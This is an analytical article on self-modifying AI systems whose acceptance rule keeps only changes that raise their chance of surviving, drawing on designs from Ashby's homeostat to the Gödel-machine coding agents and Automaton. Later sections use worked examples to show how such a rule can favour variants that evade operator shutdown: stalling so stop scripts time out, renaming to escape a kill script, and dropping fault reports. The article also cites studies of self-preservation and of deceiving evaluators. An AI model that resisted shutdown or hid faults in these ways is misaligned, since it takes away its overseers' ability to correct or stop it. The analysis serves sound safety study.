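# Self-modification rules that accept changes only if they help the system survive

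## What does it mean to accept a change only if it helps the system survive?

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can change the things that determine its own behaviour, including its written instructions, its tools, its source code, the data it learns from and, in some designs, its goal. Theorists have discussed such programs since the 1960s. Engineers now build working ones around large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots.

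Many changes to a working program do nothing useful and some break it, so a self-modifying system needs an acceptance rule, a test that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. The usual rule tests how well the system does its job. Some designers have instead proposed a survival rule, which keeps a change only if it makes the system more likely to go on running. A survival rule compares survival scores, which measure either that likelihood or a resource that stands for it, such as money or storage.

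### The loop and what it can change

*Rehearse* (2026), a paper on programs that run machine-learning experiments unattended, describes the simplest form of the loop, in which the program proposes a modification, runs it, and keeps it if the measured result improves. The program then repeats the process from its current version. A version with one proposed change is called a variant.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a working cycle in detail. The system is a research agent, a language model with tools that works on a problem for up to an hour at a time. A second model reads the records of recent runs, looks for weaknesses and proposes a single edit to the agent's instructions, tools or notes, along with a prediction of what the edit will fix. A separate program called the kernel, which the agent cannot write to, checks that the edit changes at most twelve files, all of them permitted,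 and then tests the edited agent on two sets of tasks. The kernel accepts the edit if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. Gains above 0.3 go to a human first, presumably because a gain that large may well mean the test is broken. The system tried once to adopt a playbook of lessons it had written for itself, but the edit was rejected because it exceeded the cost limit.

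Such rules often reject changes. *TDAD* (2026) reports that a loop that modified a coding tool kept four of fifteen changes, and those four raised the share of test problems solved from 12% to 60%. These figures are rough because the samples had only 5 to 25 problems.

What a change modifies matters as much as how often changes are accepted. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts self-modifications by what they change. An email filter, for example, might change a local rule, such as the list of words that mark a message as spam. It might change how it revises such rules, say by adding a word after three complaints instead of ten. Or it might change the standard by which it judges revisions, so that losing fewer messages now matters more than getting fewer complaints. Koch counts retraining by outside engineers as self-modification only if the training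 machinery is part of the system under discussion.

Existing systems can revise their procedure for making changes, but not the standard for accepting them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that rewrites its own code, relied on a fixed, human-written step to decide what to improve next. In its successor, described by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues in *Hyperagents* (2026), the program can edit that step too, but in the main experiments it cannot change the evaluation or the method of choosing which variants to build on. Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of an artificial system revising its own standard, and points out that any change to the standard must itself pass some standard, which has to stay fixed in the meantime. Designers also have practical reasons to keep the standard fixed. Ganesan's kernel includes anything that would let the agent alter its own grade, and *Agentic Safety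 is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent able to change which edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while weakening later correction.

A survival rule usually keeps the standard for judging changes fixed and lets the system revise everything else. That includes the code that handles a stop command, unless the designer protects that code from revision.

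### Four standards for keeping a change

Survival is one of several standards a system can use to decide which changes to itself to keep. Under an expected-utility rule, the system accepts a change based on its predicted benefit. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design (Schmidhuber, *Gödel Machines*, 2003), rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Under a reward-received rule, the system keeps a change based on the reward it has received since. In the success-story algorithm (Schmidhuber, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*), an agent undoes any earlier self-modification if its reward per unit of time has not risen since then. A benchmark rule uses scores on a fixed set of test problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) scores each variant on programming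 tasks and gives high scorers more chances to produce further variants. Under a survival rule, the system keeps what prolongs its existence. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026), a language model trains only on those of its own actions that gained it usable storage space.

These categories overlap. Schmidhuber notes that the Gödel machine's utility takes into account actions that extend its expected lifespan, since running longer allows it to collect more reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any variant that fails to compile or can no longer edit code, which is a minimal test of viability. In both designs, though, continued operation is a means to another goal, while under a survival rule the designer scores continued operation itself.

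### The rule as a formula

Write A for the current system, m for a proposed change, A + m for the variant, and S for the survival score. The survival rule is then:

accept m if S(A + m) > S(A)

The formula has the same form as the acceptance condition that Dong, Xia and colleagues give for robots and other self-improving agents in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026). Their score is the success rate on later tasks, and the system keeps a change if that rate does not fall, so their condition uses "at least as great as" where the survival rule uses "greater than". *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defends the strict inequality on the grounds that self-modification isn't worth the trouble if it brings no improvement.

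A rule that requires the survival score to rise (>) rejects a change that doubles the quality of the system's work but leaves that score the same. A rule that only requires the score not to fall (≥) accepts that change, but it also accepts any other change that has no effect on survival. The loop in *TDAD* deliberately kept changes that left its score the same so that the search could explore more widely.

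A larger difficulty is that S is undefined until the designer decides what must survive, for how long, what counts as death, and how to measure the result.

Whether a system survives a change depends on what counts as the system. The running process is the obvious candidate, but the weights, which are the numbers a trained network computes with, can outlast any process that loads them. A goal can also carry over into new weights, and a line of descendants can continue even though every member eventually stops. If engineers shut a system down overnight, retrain it to pursue a new goal and restart it in the morning, the lineage continues, but the old process and the old goal are gone. Dodgson and colleagues move between units without settling on one. In their account, storage matters because it can hold copies of the agent or of its training data, the loop itself keeps or drops behaviours,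 and each newly trained model replaces its predecessor. Koch treats the general problem as one of identity, because once a system can revise its own mechanisms and standards, it is unclear what has to stay constant for the later system to be the same one.

The time horizon can reverse a verdict. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) treats survival as the probability of lasting through many steps in a row. If h₁ is the chance that the system stops on day one, h₂ the chance that it stops on day two having got that far, and so on, the score over n days is:

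S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

A system with a 1% chance of stopping each day has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days and about a 40% chance of lasting 90. If a change halves the daily risk but introduces a fault that is certain to stop the system on day 60, the chance of lasting 30 days rises to 86%, while the chance of lasting 90 days falls to zero. The system therefore accepts the change if its rule measures survival over 30 days and rejects it if the rule measures survival over 90.

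How a system behaves under a survival rule depends on what counts as death, as an experiment with video games shows. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes two survival versions of the Atari game Boxing. In one, a single punch from the opponent kills the player, so the player can survive only by dodging every punch. The other is more forgiving and leaves room to fight. Players sometimes avoided death by exploiting flaws in how the experimenters had built a game. For an AI system at work, the definition has to account for two kinds of ending. A breakdown is a stop caused by a fault, an attack or a lack of resources. An operator shutdown is a stop chosen by the people responsible for the system. A score that only checks whether the process is still running treats the two alike, and a score that counts only breakdowns as death needs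 a reliable way to tell them apart.

Measuring survival directly is slow because each trial gives only a yes or a no. If a variant survives 90% of the time and the designer runs a hundred trials, the estimate has a standard error of three percentage points, so the designer could easily miss an improvement from 90% to 92%. A resource can be measured after every action. Dodgson and colleagues use storage space, and suggest money as an alternative. They argue that storage is more than a proxy for survival, since an agent with more of it can keep more backups of itself. This seems too strong, because when the agent in their experiment damages its simulated computer network beyond use, the software around it generates a new network and the work resumes. The agent survives even when it ruins its surroundings, so gaining storage is still only an indirect measure of survival.

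### Robustness is something else

A survival score measures something different from robustness, which is how well a system keeps doing its task when conditions change or parts fail. The two often rise together, because a crashed program does no work, but not always. Imagine a program that controls the pumps in a flood-prone tunnel. When a sensor fails, it estimates the water level from the others, and when the network drops, it carries on with local data. After three good years, the operators tell it to stop, and it does. Stopping ends its survival but doesn't make it less robust. A process can also survive because nobody can get rid of it, even though it no longer pumps any water.

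*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) helps explain why a system's survival can differ from its doing its job. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a living cell all persist, but the norms behind their persistence have different origins. A thermostat has the function that its user or designer gives it, whereas the parts of an organism have their function because they help maintain the organism. By that distinction, the pump controller that stops on command is doing its job, as a thermostat does, and a designer who scores it on survival is applying a standard that suits a living cell.

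Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct, retrain or shut it down without interference. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and asks for more than stopping on command. A corrigible system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. This last requirement limits which changes an acceptance rule may let the system keep, however well they score. Corrigibility appeals partly because, as Nayebi (2026) explains, a designer who aims for it need not first specify all of human value; it is enough that people can still correct the system if it goes wrong.

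### Three ways to resist the switch

Self-preservation here means behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses a system's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. The definition is based on behaviour because reasons are hard to determine. In the experiments of *SurvAIval* (2026), language-model agents that showed self-preservation cited what would happen to them 37% of the time, the work they had been given 30% of the time, and the people affected 19% of the time. *SurvAIval* acknowledges that stated reasons cannot establish an agent's actual motives.

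Still, the possible reasons differ in ways worth naming. Instrumental self-preservation is a means to some other goal. An agent that wants to fetch coffee cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, and Soares and colleagues hold that nearly any goal gives a capable agent an incentive of this sort. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that the inference needs further assumptions, since staying on can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. (An agent might want the coffee and also want to do as its owner asks.)

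A system has terminal self-preservation if it pursues its own survival as an end in itself. Clean examples are hard to find. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions the worry that an agent might replace its goal with something trivial and from then on strive only to survive. It imagines a chess program that exploits a bug to give itself a perfect score forever, after which it only has to make sure that nobody reverses the change. The program may appear to value its own existence, but it protects itself for the sake of the score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a mechanism that could produce terminal self-preservation. An agent that earns credit for each step towards being shut down, and mistakes that credit for its goal, may stay on indefinitely to collect more, though one could argue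 that this agent also preserves itself for the credit.

A system shows selected self-preservation when it has a self-preserving behaviour because earlier rounds kept the variants that had it. Suppose a random edit changes the name under which a program runs, while the operators' stop script searches for the old name. The script doesn't find the program, which keeps running. If the test happened to include a stop command, and the score counted every stop as a death, this variant would outscore its parent and the loop would keep it. Yet the program contains no representation of shutdown, no plan and no preference about its future. Koch makes the general point that how deep a modification goes is independent of whether the system represents what it is modifying.

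A system shaped by selection can still have goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about trained AI systems, argues that selection strengthens whatever internal patterns cause the behaviour it favours. The pattern may be a desire for continued influence itself, a desire for something else that continued influence would help bring about, or a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to score well. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the best-performing versions of all these patterns motivate the same behaviour. They may lead to very different behaviour once the system leaves the conditions under which selection took place. A survival score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a selected behaviour is an end in itself, a means to another goal, or neither.

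A designer might adopt a survival rule only to get a program that can withstand faults, attacks and running out of money. Would applying the rule repeatedly also produce a program that resists its operators? If so, could the designer choose the unit, horizon, definition of death and measure so that the program withstands those threats without resisting its operators?

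## Who has built or proposed such rules, and why?

People have made survival a test for self-modification for different reasons, and few of them wanted a machine that would defend itself. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how a brain adapts. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio wanted machines that care how things turn out. The engineers behind recent coding agents mostly needed variants that still ran after an edit. Their designs also differ in what may change, what the test measures and what counts as death.

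### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby completed the homeostat in March 1948 at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, using four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit has a pivoted magnet and puts out a current that depends on how far the magnet has swung from its central position. Each current runs to all four units, so every magnet's movement affects the others and itself. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive, such as its body temperature. In the homeostat, the positions of the magnets represent these variables.

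A cycle starts with all four magnets near the centre. An experimenter pushes one of them or reverses a connection between two units. If the wiring is stable, the currents bring the magnets back and nothing else happens. If it is unstable, the currents make each swing larger until a magnet passes its limit. A relay then closes, and a rotary switch in that unit moves one step, which gives the unit new connection strengths. Ashby filled the switch's 25 positions with values from a table of random numbers. If the magnet is still outside its limit a few seconds later, the switch steps again. Once the magnet stays within its limit, the switch stops and the machine keeps that setting.

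Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability because it adds a second level of correction, in which the switches correct the currents that correct the magnets. The four switches allow 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. The machine keeps the first setting it tries that holds the magnets within limits, without comparing settings as the formula S(A + m) > S(A) requires. It tests each setting by operating under it, so an animal that learned this way would have to survive its failed trials.

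Random search of this kind becomes slow in a large machine. If ten switches each have an even chance of landing on a suitable setting, and all ten must be right at once, the machine needs 1,024 trials on average. If each switch can keep a good setting while the others go on searching, it needs only about five rounds. Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system must consist of loosely connected parts that can settle separately.

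The homeostat cannot distinguish an experimenter's intervention from any other disturbance. When somebody reverses a connection, the switches step until the machine is stable again, which cancels the effect of the change. The machine cannot respond to a power cut, because its relays and switches run on the same supply. It therefore resists some of its operator's corrections but not shutdown, only because of which events its mechanism can respond to.

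Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots in a paper published in 2000. The robots had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network, and their task was to drive towards lights. Each artificial neuron had an acceptable range of activity. Its incoming connections changed strength only when its activity left that range, and they kept changing until it returned. Di Paolo produced the networks with an evolutionary search that rewarded both reaching the light and keeping the neurons in range.

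Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change the robots had never experienced during the search. At first they drove away from the light. That also disturbed their neurons' activity, so the connections began to change, and after some time robots started to approach the light again. Di Paolo had hoped for this kind of recovery from damage nobody had planned for.

The recovery depends on a link between the neurons' condition and the task. A neuron can stay in range without light, so the evolutionary search had to create that link by rewarding task performance and staying in range together. Without it, the connections could stop changing as soon as the neurons were back in range, even if the robot was still driving the wrong way. The rule also has no equivalent of death, since a neuron outside its range only causes further changes.

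### Machines with something at stake

Man and Damasio proposed a more ambitious use of the same principle in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). A living thing must regulate itself to survive, and in their account it senses through feelings how well it is doing so. Events therefore matter to an animal even if no one has set it a task, whereas losing a game does a chess program no harm.

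Their remedy is to give machines bodies that can come to harm. They suggest soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot can register strain or damage, and learning methods that connect what it sees and hears with the effect on its own condition. Changes to the robot's behaviour and to what it has learned are measured by the state of its body, and death means the failure of that body. They hope such a machine could judge unfamiliar situations without a programmer having assigned a value to each, and that its actions would have some meaning for the machine itself.

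The proposal is weakest where it moves from self-concern to care for others. A robot that minds being damaged has a reason to protect itself, but this gives it no reason to mind damage to people. Man and Damasio recognise this and suggest linking the robot's feelings to those of others, so that it has empathy as well as self-regard. That seems sensible, but the robot's good behaviour then depends on the added link. If operators decide to dismantle a healthy robot, its concern for its own condition gives it a reason to resist, and only its empathy could give it a reason to comply. This worry about shutdown applies whether or not such regulation amounts to feeling, which is a separate dispute.

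*Human Simulation Computation* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems built around language models. The system's primary objective is to maintain and improve its ability to exist and operate, which includes preserving its power supply and avoiding damage. The design also allows for goals that benefit other people. The system uses its goals to filter the language model's output, either by constraining the model beforehand or by choosing among its candidate answers. It can also reorder its goals after experience, for example by giving safety more weight.

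### Goertzel's metagoals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel addresses a different problem, that a system able to rewrite its own goals might change them too much or too fast. He proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. He thinks that making part of the system unchangeable will fail at human-level intelligence and above, because the adaptable parts will find ways around the fixed part, or the system will persuade or bribe somebody to alter it.

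The simplest version requires each revision of the goals to be smaller than the one before. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, N the interval between revisions, and d a measure of how far apart two sets of goals are. The metagoal is then:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)), where c is less than 1

If the first revision has size 10 and c is 0.5, the next is smaller than 5, the one after that is smaller than 2.5, and all the later revisions together add up to less than 10. But if c is 0.9, the later revisions can add up to almost 90, so the goals may still change a lot before they settle.

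The mathematics behind this is the contraction mapping theorem, which concerns a process that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a factor c. Under suitable conditions, such a process has exactly one fixed point, a state that it leaves unchanged, and repeating the process leads there from any starting point. Because chance events keep disturbing the system and its surroundings, Goertzel applies the theorem to the probabilities of the system's possible states rather than to a single state. The fixed point is therefore a steady pattern of small changes. For example, if each round halves the size of the previous revision and outside events then add 1, the revisions settle at a size of 2 rather than zero.

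Goertzel offers this as a sketch of a proof, and one step looks doubtful. The metagoal makes successive revisions of one system smaller, so that system's goals settle down, but the theorem needs two different systems to become more alike. Two systems could both obey the metagoal and still settle on different goals, such as curing disease and collecting stamps.

Goertzel also lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or a rare event might shift its goals drastically. The measure of distance might miss changes that matter. Later self-modifications might work around the metagoal, which is much the same weakness Goertzel finds in unchangeable parts.

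A second family of metagoals lets the goals keep changing at a limited pace. One of these metagoals relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous process on a suitably bounded set has at least one fixed point but gives no simple method for finding one. The system would therefore have to search for self-modifications that keep it near such a point, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself. In the more elaborate versions, the metagoal and the measure of distance can also change.

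Goertzel combines these metagoals and adds a condition about survival. Ordinarily the system lets its goals evolve at a moderate pace, or holds them stable if that seems safer. If its goals go badly unsatisfied for long enough, it accepts a greater risk of faster change. If survival or growth seems infeasible under both metagoals, it may set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. The system itself judges when this exception applies. If its operators announced that they would shut it down the next week, the exception would seem to apply, and the limits on goal change would lapse just when the operators most needed them. Goertzel hopes only to bias such systems towards gradual change, and does not promise control.

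*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) uses a related contraction condition to stop small disturbances from growing into large changes of behaviour over a few cycles. It places two overgoals above the agent's ordinary goals. One of them, individuation, combines self-preservation and a coherent identity with respect for safety limits. Self-preservation and respect for safety limits will often favour the same actions, since a reckless agent may break itself, but they conflict if the safety limit is an off switch.

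### Coding agents that must still be able to edit

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, variants of an agent that compile and can still edit code join an archive of possible parents. Zhang and colleagues use ten programming tasks to check the editing, because a variant that cannot edit code cannot modify itself any further. An agent may change its own tools and working methods, but not the underlying language model, the archive or the method of choosing parents. Survival here means admission to the archive, and admitted variants are never removed.

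Variants do compete for the chance to reproduce. An agent's weight in the draw for the next parent is

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of test tasks it solved, c now stands for the number of its working children, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A childless agent that solves 50% of the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children its weight has fallen to 0.05, and the two are almost level. The rule thus spreads attempts across the archive and rewards skill at programming. It gives no credit for running longer.

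Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working variant, the best score reached only 23%. The entry requirement was the same in both runs, so it cannot account for the difference.

Zhang and colleagues reported that, on SWE-bench, 51.3% of edits left a working agent in the full system, compared with 32.5% in a version where the initial agent edited every descendant. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, re-examined the public logs and found nearly the same rates, 49% when the agents edited themselves and 33% when the initial agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the gap was much wider, at 75% against 23%.

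In the first half of the SWE-bench runs, the two versions performed about equally, with 43% and 42% of edits yielding a working agent. In the second half, the self-editing agents rose to 55%, while the fixed editor fell to 23%. More than half of the final gap came from the fixed editor's decline, as it had to work on code increasingly different from its own. Rong He compares the result to the evolution of mutational robustness, in which organisms come to tolerate mutations better. The comparison is plausible, but it is unclear from the logs whether the self-editing agents became easier to edit or better at editing.

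The same reanalysis casts doubt on whether the agents were skilfully repairing their own weaknesses. Before each edit, the system usually shows a language model one task that the parent failed and asks for an improvement. Of 145 such edits, 12 fixed the task shown, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Rong He then simulated the process with edits that sometimes helped and sometimes harmed but had no effect on average. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the real system. Because the simulation used measurements from the same runs, it shows that selection among aimless edits could have produced the improvement, but not that it did. Under a survival rule, selection could produce self-preservation in the same way.

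Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, noticed that an agent with a high score often has disappointing descendants, while a mediocre one may have successful ones. Their program therefore judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, rather than by its own score alone. It pools every test that members of the clade have taken and calculates the share they passed.

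If an agent passes 12 of 20 tests and its three children pass 3 of 20 each, its clade (the agent and its children) has passed 21 of 80, or 26%. If a second agent passes 8 of 20 but its three children pass 12 each, its clade has passed 44 of 80, or 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first agent as a parent if both had the same number of working children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would probably choose the second. It chooses partly at random, so that clades with few test results still get a chance.

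Wang and colleagues found that clade scores predicted an agent's long-run productivity much better than the measures used by earlier systems. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the earlier measures. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing a clade's prospects exactly would be enough to reproduce the decisions of the original Gödel machine. One assumption is that the tests can be restarted as often as necessary, whereas the original design covers a machine that runs only once and cannot try again after a fatal mistake.

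An agent in this system earns credit for the tests its line passes, not for how long it or its line lasts, although a descendant that cannot run will pass no tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this way of choosing parents and gave the editor better evidence, such as a comparison with an agent from another line that had attempted the same task. Their changes raised one model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without giving survival a larger role.

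### An agent that pays for its own computer

Conway Research's *Automaton*, created by Sigil Wen, is an open-source program that gives a language-model agent a cryptocurrency wallet, a rented computer and the means to earn the money it needs to survive. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen built it around a new payment standard that lets software buy services without a person approving each purchase. The aim was an agent that needs no human operator because it earns enough to cover its own costs.

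The agent's wallet balance determines how it runs. In the normal tier, it uses a leading language model and has all its functions. In the low-compute tier, it switches to a cheaper model, checks in less often and drops nonessential tasks. In the critical tier, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any way to earn money. At a balance of zero, the agent is considered dead and the program stops.

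While it runs, the agent can edit its source code, install tools, acquire new skills and change its own schedule. It also keeps a file describing its developing identity. A rate limit on modifications guards against runaway change, and the program logs every edit so that the creator can inspect it. No test checks in advance whether an edit helps survival, but if the agent's income falls after an edit, it eventually runs out of money. A successful agent can start a child with its own wallet, and the project expects selection to decide which lineages last.

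The agent may not edit its constitution, which passes unchanged to every child agent. The first of its three laws forbids harming people, deceiving them or breaking into other systems, and explicitly overrides survival. The second requires the agent to earn its existence through honest work and to accept death rather than break the first law. The third forbids the agent to deny what it is and gives its creator full audit rights. It also states that obeying strangers is not a virtue.

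These laws address the most obvious danger of a survival rule, that an agent short of money will steal, but the wallet does not enforce them. Conway Research describes honest work as the only path to survival, but stolen money would keep the agent running just as well, and so does money from the creator, who can add funds with a built-in command. The project also calls the agent's death "physics", though it is a billing policy that the hosting company could change. The laws protect the creator's right to inspect the agent but do not require it to stop when told to. And if Goertzel is right about unchangeable parts, a protected text may not restrain an agent that can rewrite almost everything around it.

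Wen presented Automaton as the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied "Bro, this is wrong", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* points out that the child agents Automaton creates inherit its constitution but develop their own survival strategies.

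### Three roles for survival

These designs use survival in three ways. Some treat it as a minimum requirement, rejecting changes that fall below a threshold and giving no extra credit to those that pass. Others treat it as a score to be raised, rewarding every improvement however safe the system already is. A third group makes it a condition of the environment. These designs do not test individual changes, and systems that cannot keep themselves going stop. Dodgson and colleagues' storage-based training uses survival as a score. Di Paolo's robots combine a minimum requirement with a score, since each neuron only had to stay within its range, but the evolutionary search rewarded robots for keeping their neurons there.

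| Role of survival | Design | Measure | What counts as death or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | Ashby's homeostat | Position of each magnet | A magnet passes its limit |
| Minimum requirement | Goertzel's combined metagoals | The system's own estimate of its prospects | Survival or growth looks infeasible |
| Minimum requirement | Darwin Gödel Machine | Ability to run and edit code | Exclusion from the archive |
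| Minimum requirement, through test results | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Tests passed by an agent and its descendants | A line that stops passing tests |
| Score to be raised | Di Paolo's evolutionary search | Neurons in range, and success at reaching lights | A low score in the search |
| Score to be raised | Man and Damasio's feeling machines | Condition of the robot's body | Failure of the body |
| Score to be raised | *Human Simulation Computation* | Ability to exist and operate | Loss of power, or damage |
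| Condition of the environment | Automaton | Money in the wallet | A balance of zero |

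## Does the rule favour variants that avoid being shut down?

The rule can favour variants that avoid being shut down, even if nothing in the system wants or plans this. The renamed program that escaped its operators' stop script was one case of self-preservation produced by selection. A worked example shows how strong the effect is and what it depends on.

### Four edits to one program

Imagine a program with a 0.10 chance of breaking down in any month. If it does not break down, there is a 0.05 chance that its operators shut it down. Its survival score for the month is the chance that it avoids both:

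S = (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.05) = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

A loop now tests four edits against this original. Variant A retries failed network connections, which halves the breakdowns. Variant B responds to stop requests so slowly that half of the operators' stop scripts time out. Variant C reports its own faults, and the operators who read the reports shut it down more often. Variant D combines the changes from A and C.

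| Variant | Breakdown risk | Shutdown risk | S | Does the rule keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.855 | |
| A: fewer breakdowns | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | Yes |
| B: escapes half of the shutdowns | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.8775 | Yes |
| C: reports its own faults | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.828 | No |
| D: A and C together | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.874 | Yes |

The rule keeps B for the same reason it keeps A. B's change raises the program's chance of lasting a year from 15% to 21%. Whoever or whatever wrote the edit may not have considered shutdown, since slow replies are a common side effect of other changes.

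The rule rejects C, although Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider the reporting of broken safety measures part of corrigibility. However, C would pass if operators used fault reports to repair the program and the repairs brought the breakdown risk below about 0.07.

The rule accepts fault reporting in D because it comes with better network handling, but the reporting probably won't last. Once D is the current version, an edit that deletes only the reports raises S from 0.874 to 0.9025, so the rule accepts that edit. Unwelcome traits can also be accepted alongside useful ones. Suppose an edit meant for crashes restarts the program whenever it stops, which also undoes some of the operators' shutdowns. If it halved both risks, S would be 0.926, higher than for any variant in the table.

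### Why the pressure shifts towards operators

Let b be the breakdown risk and d the shutdown risk. Halving breakdowns raises S by b(1 − d)/2, and halving shutdowns raises it by d(1 − b)/2. In the original program, with b at 0.10 and d at 0.05, these gains are 0.0475 and 0.0225, so halving breakdowns helps more. After many improvements, b might be 0.01. Halving breakdowns then raises S by only 0.00475, while halving shutdowns raises it by 0.02475. Halving shutdowns helps more whenever b is less than d, which in this example means once the breakdown risk falls below 0.05.

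Shutdown by operators now accounts for about five-sixths of the remaining risk, up from a third. Avoiding it helps survival about as much as before, but edits that reduce other risks now have little left to gain. A rule that accepts any increase in survival would keep both kinds of edit at either stage. The shift matters more if the loop picks the best of several variants, or if its tests are too short to detect small gains.

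*On Reward Function for Survival* defines the agent's reward at each step as the logarithm of its chance of still being alive at the next. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the shutdown and breakdown risks contribute separately to the reward. Halving the shutdown risk adds 0.026 however reliable the program is, while halving the breakdown risk b adds 0.054 when b is 0.10 and 0.005 when b is 0.01.

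Fault reporting also becomes harder to justify. At a breakdown risk of 0.01, the program scores 0.9405. If reporting raises the shutdown risk to 0.08, S cannot exceed 0.92, even if the resulting repairs eliminate breakdowns. The rule would now reject D, which it accepted earlier.

This calculation holds the shutdown risk fixed, which may be unrealistic. If operators mostly stop the program because it malfunctions, a more reliable program will also face fewer shutdowns, and the shift will be smaller. The shift will be largest if operators stop the program for reasons unrelated to faults, such as a change of plan, a cheaper replacement, or worry that the program is too good at something.

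### The same argument for a population

The table compares each variant with a single parent, but some loops keep many versions at once. The Price equation, published by George Price in 1972, describes how the average of any trait changes in such a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as background to a model of AI systems that design their own successors:

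z̄(t + 1) − z̄(t) = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ xₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here z is the trait, which is 1 for versions with B's slow response to stop requests and 0 for the rest, so its average z̄ is the share of versions with the slow response. Fitness, f, is the rate at which a version contributes copies to the next round, and f̄ is average fitness. The first term on the right is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive if versions with the trait leave more copies than average.

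The second term measures how the trait changes when versions produce successors. For each type n, xₙ is its share of the population after selection, zₙ is its value of the trait, and z′ₙ is the average value among its successors. The term is negative if editing tends to remove the trait.

Suppose that 10% of versions respond slowly, and that fitness equals the survival score. The first term is then 0.0024, so one monthly round of selection raises the share from 10% to about 10.24%. With that advantage, the trait would take about 85 rounds to reach half the population. Change is much faster in a loop that keeps only the parent or the variant, because a single accepted edit replaces the whole population.

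Suppose later edits happen to restore the quick response in 5% of the slow versions' offspring. The second term is then −0.005, which outweighs selection, so the trait becomes rarer. The two effects balance at a restoration rate of about 2.3% per round. Whether a weakly favoured trait spreads can therefore depend as much on the changes the editor tends to make as on the score.

This question is especially relevant to AI systems that write their own successors. Harris points out that mutations in DNA are small and random, whereas a designed successor may have little in common with its parent. Without further assumptions, average fitness in Harris's model does not have to rise.

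Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real capability, selection favours both deception and capability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement. A survival score would be objective in that sense and would leave no evaluator to deceive, but it would still reward variant B.

### What the argument requires

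The first condition is that versions differ in how they respond to shutdown and that later versions inherit these differences. Language models do differ in their responses. In *SurvAIval*, reducing the pressure on agents cut one model's rate of blocking an unwanted outcome by 39 percentage points but barely changed another's. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants, and an edit that impairs the response to stop commands could persist in the same way.

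Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that inheritance requires only some similarity between versions, not exact copying. Hendrycks also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's stricter condition that the trait itself must help cause the difference in success. Fault reporting in variant D does not meet this condition because it succeeds only through what accompanies it, so a later edit can remove it and benefit the system.

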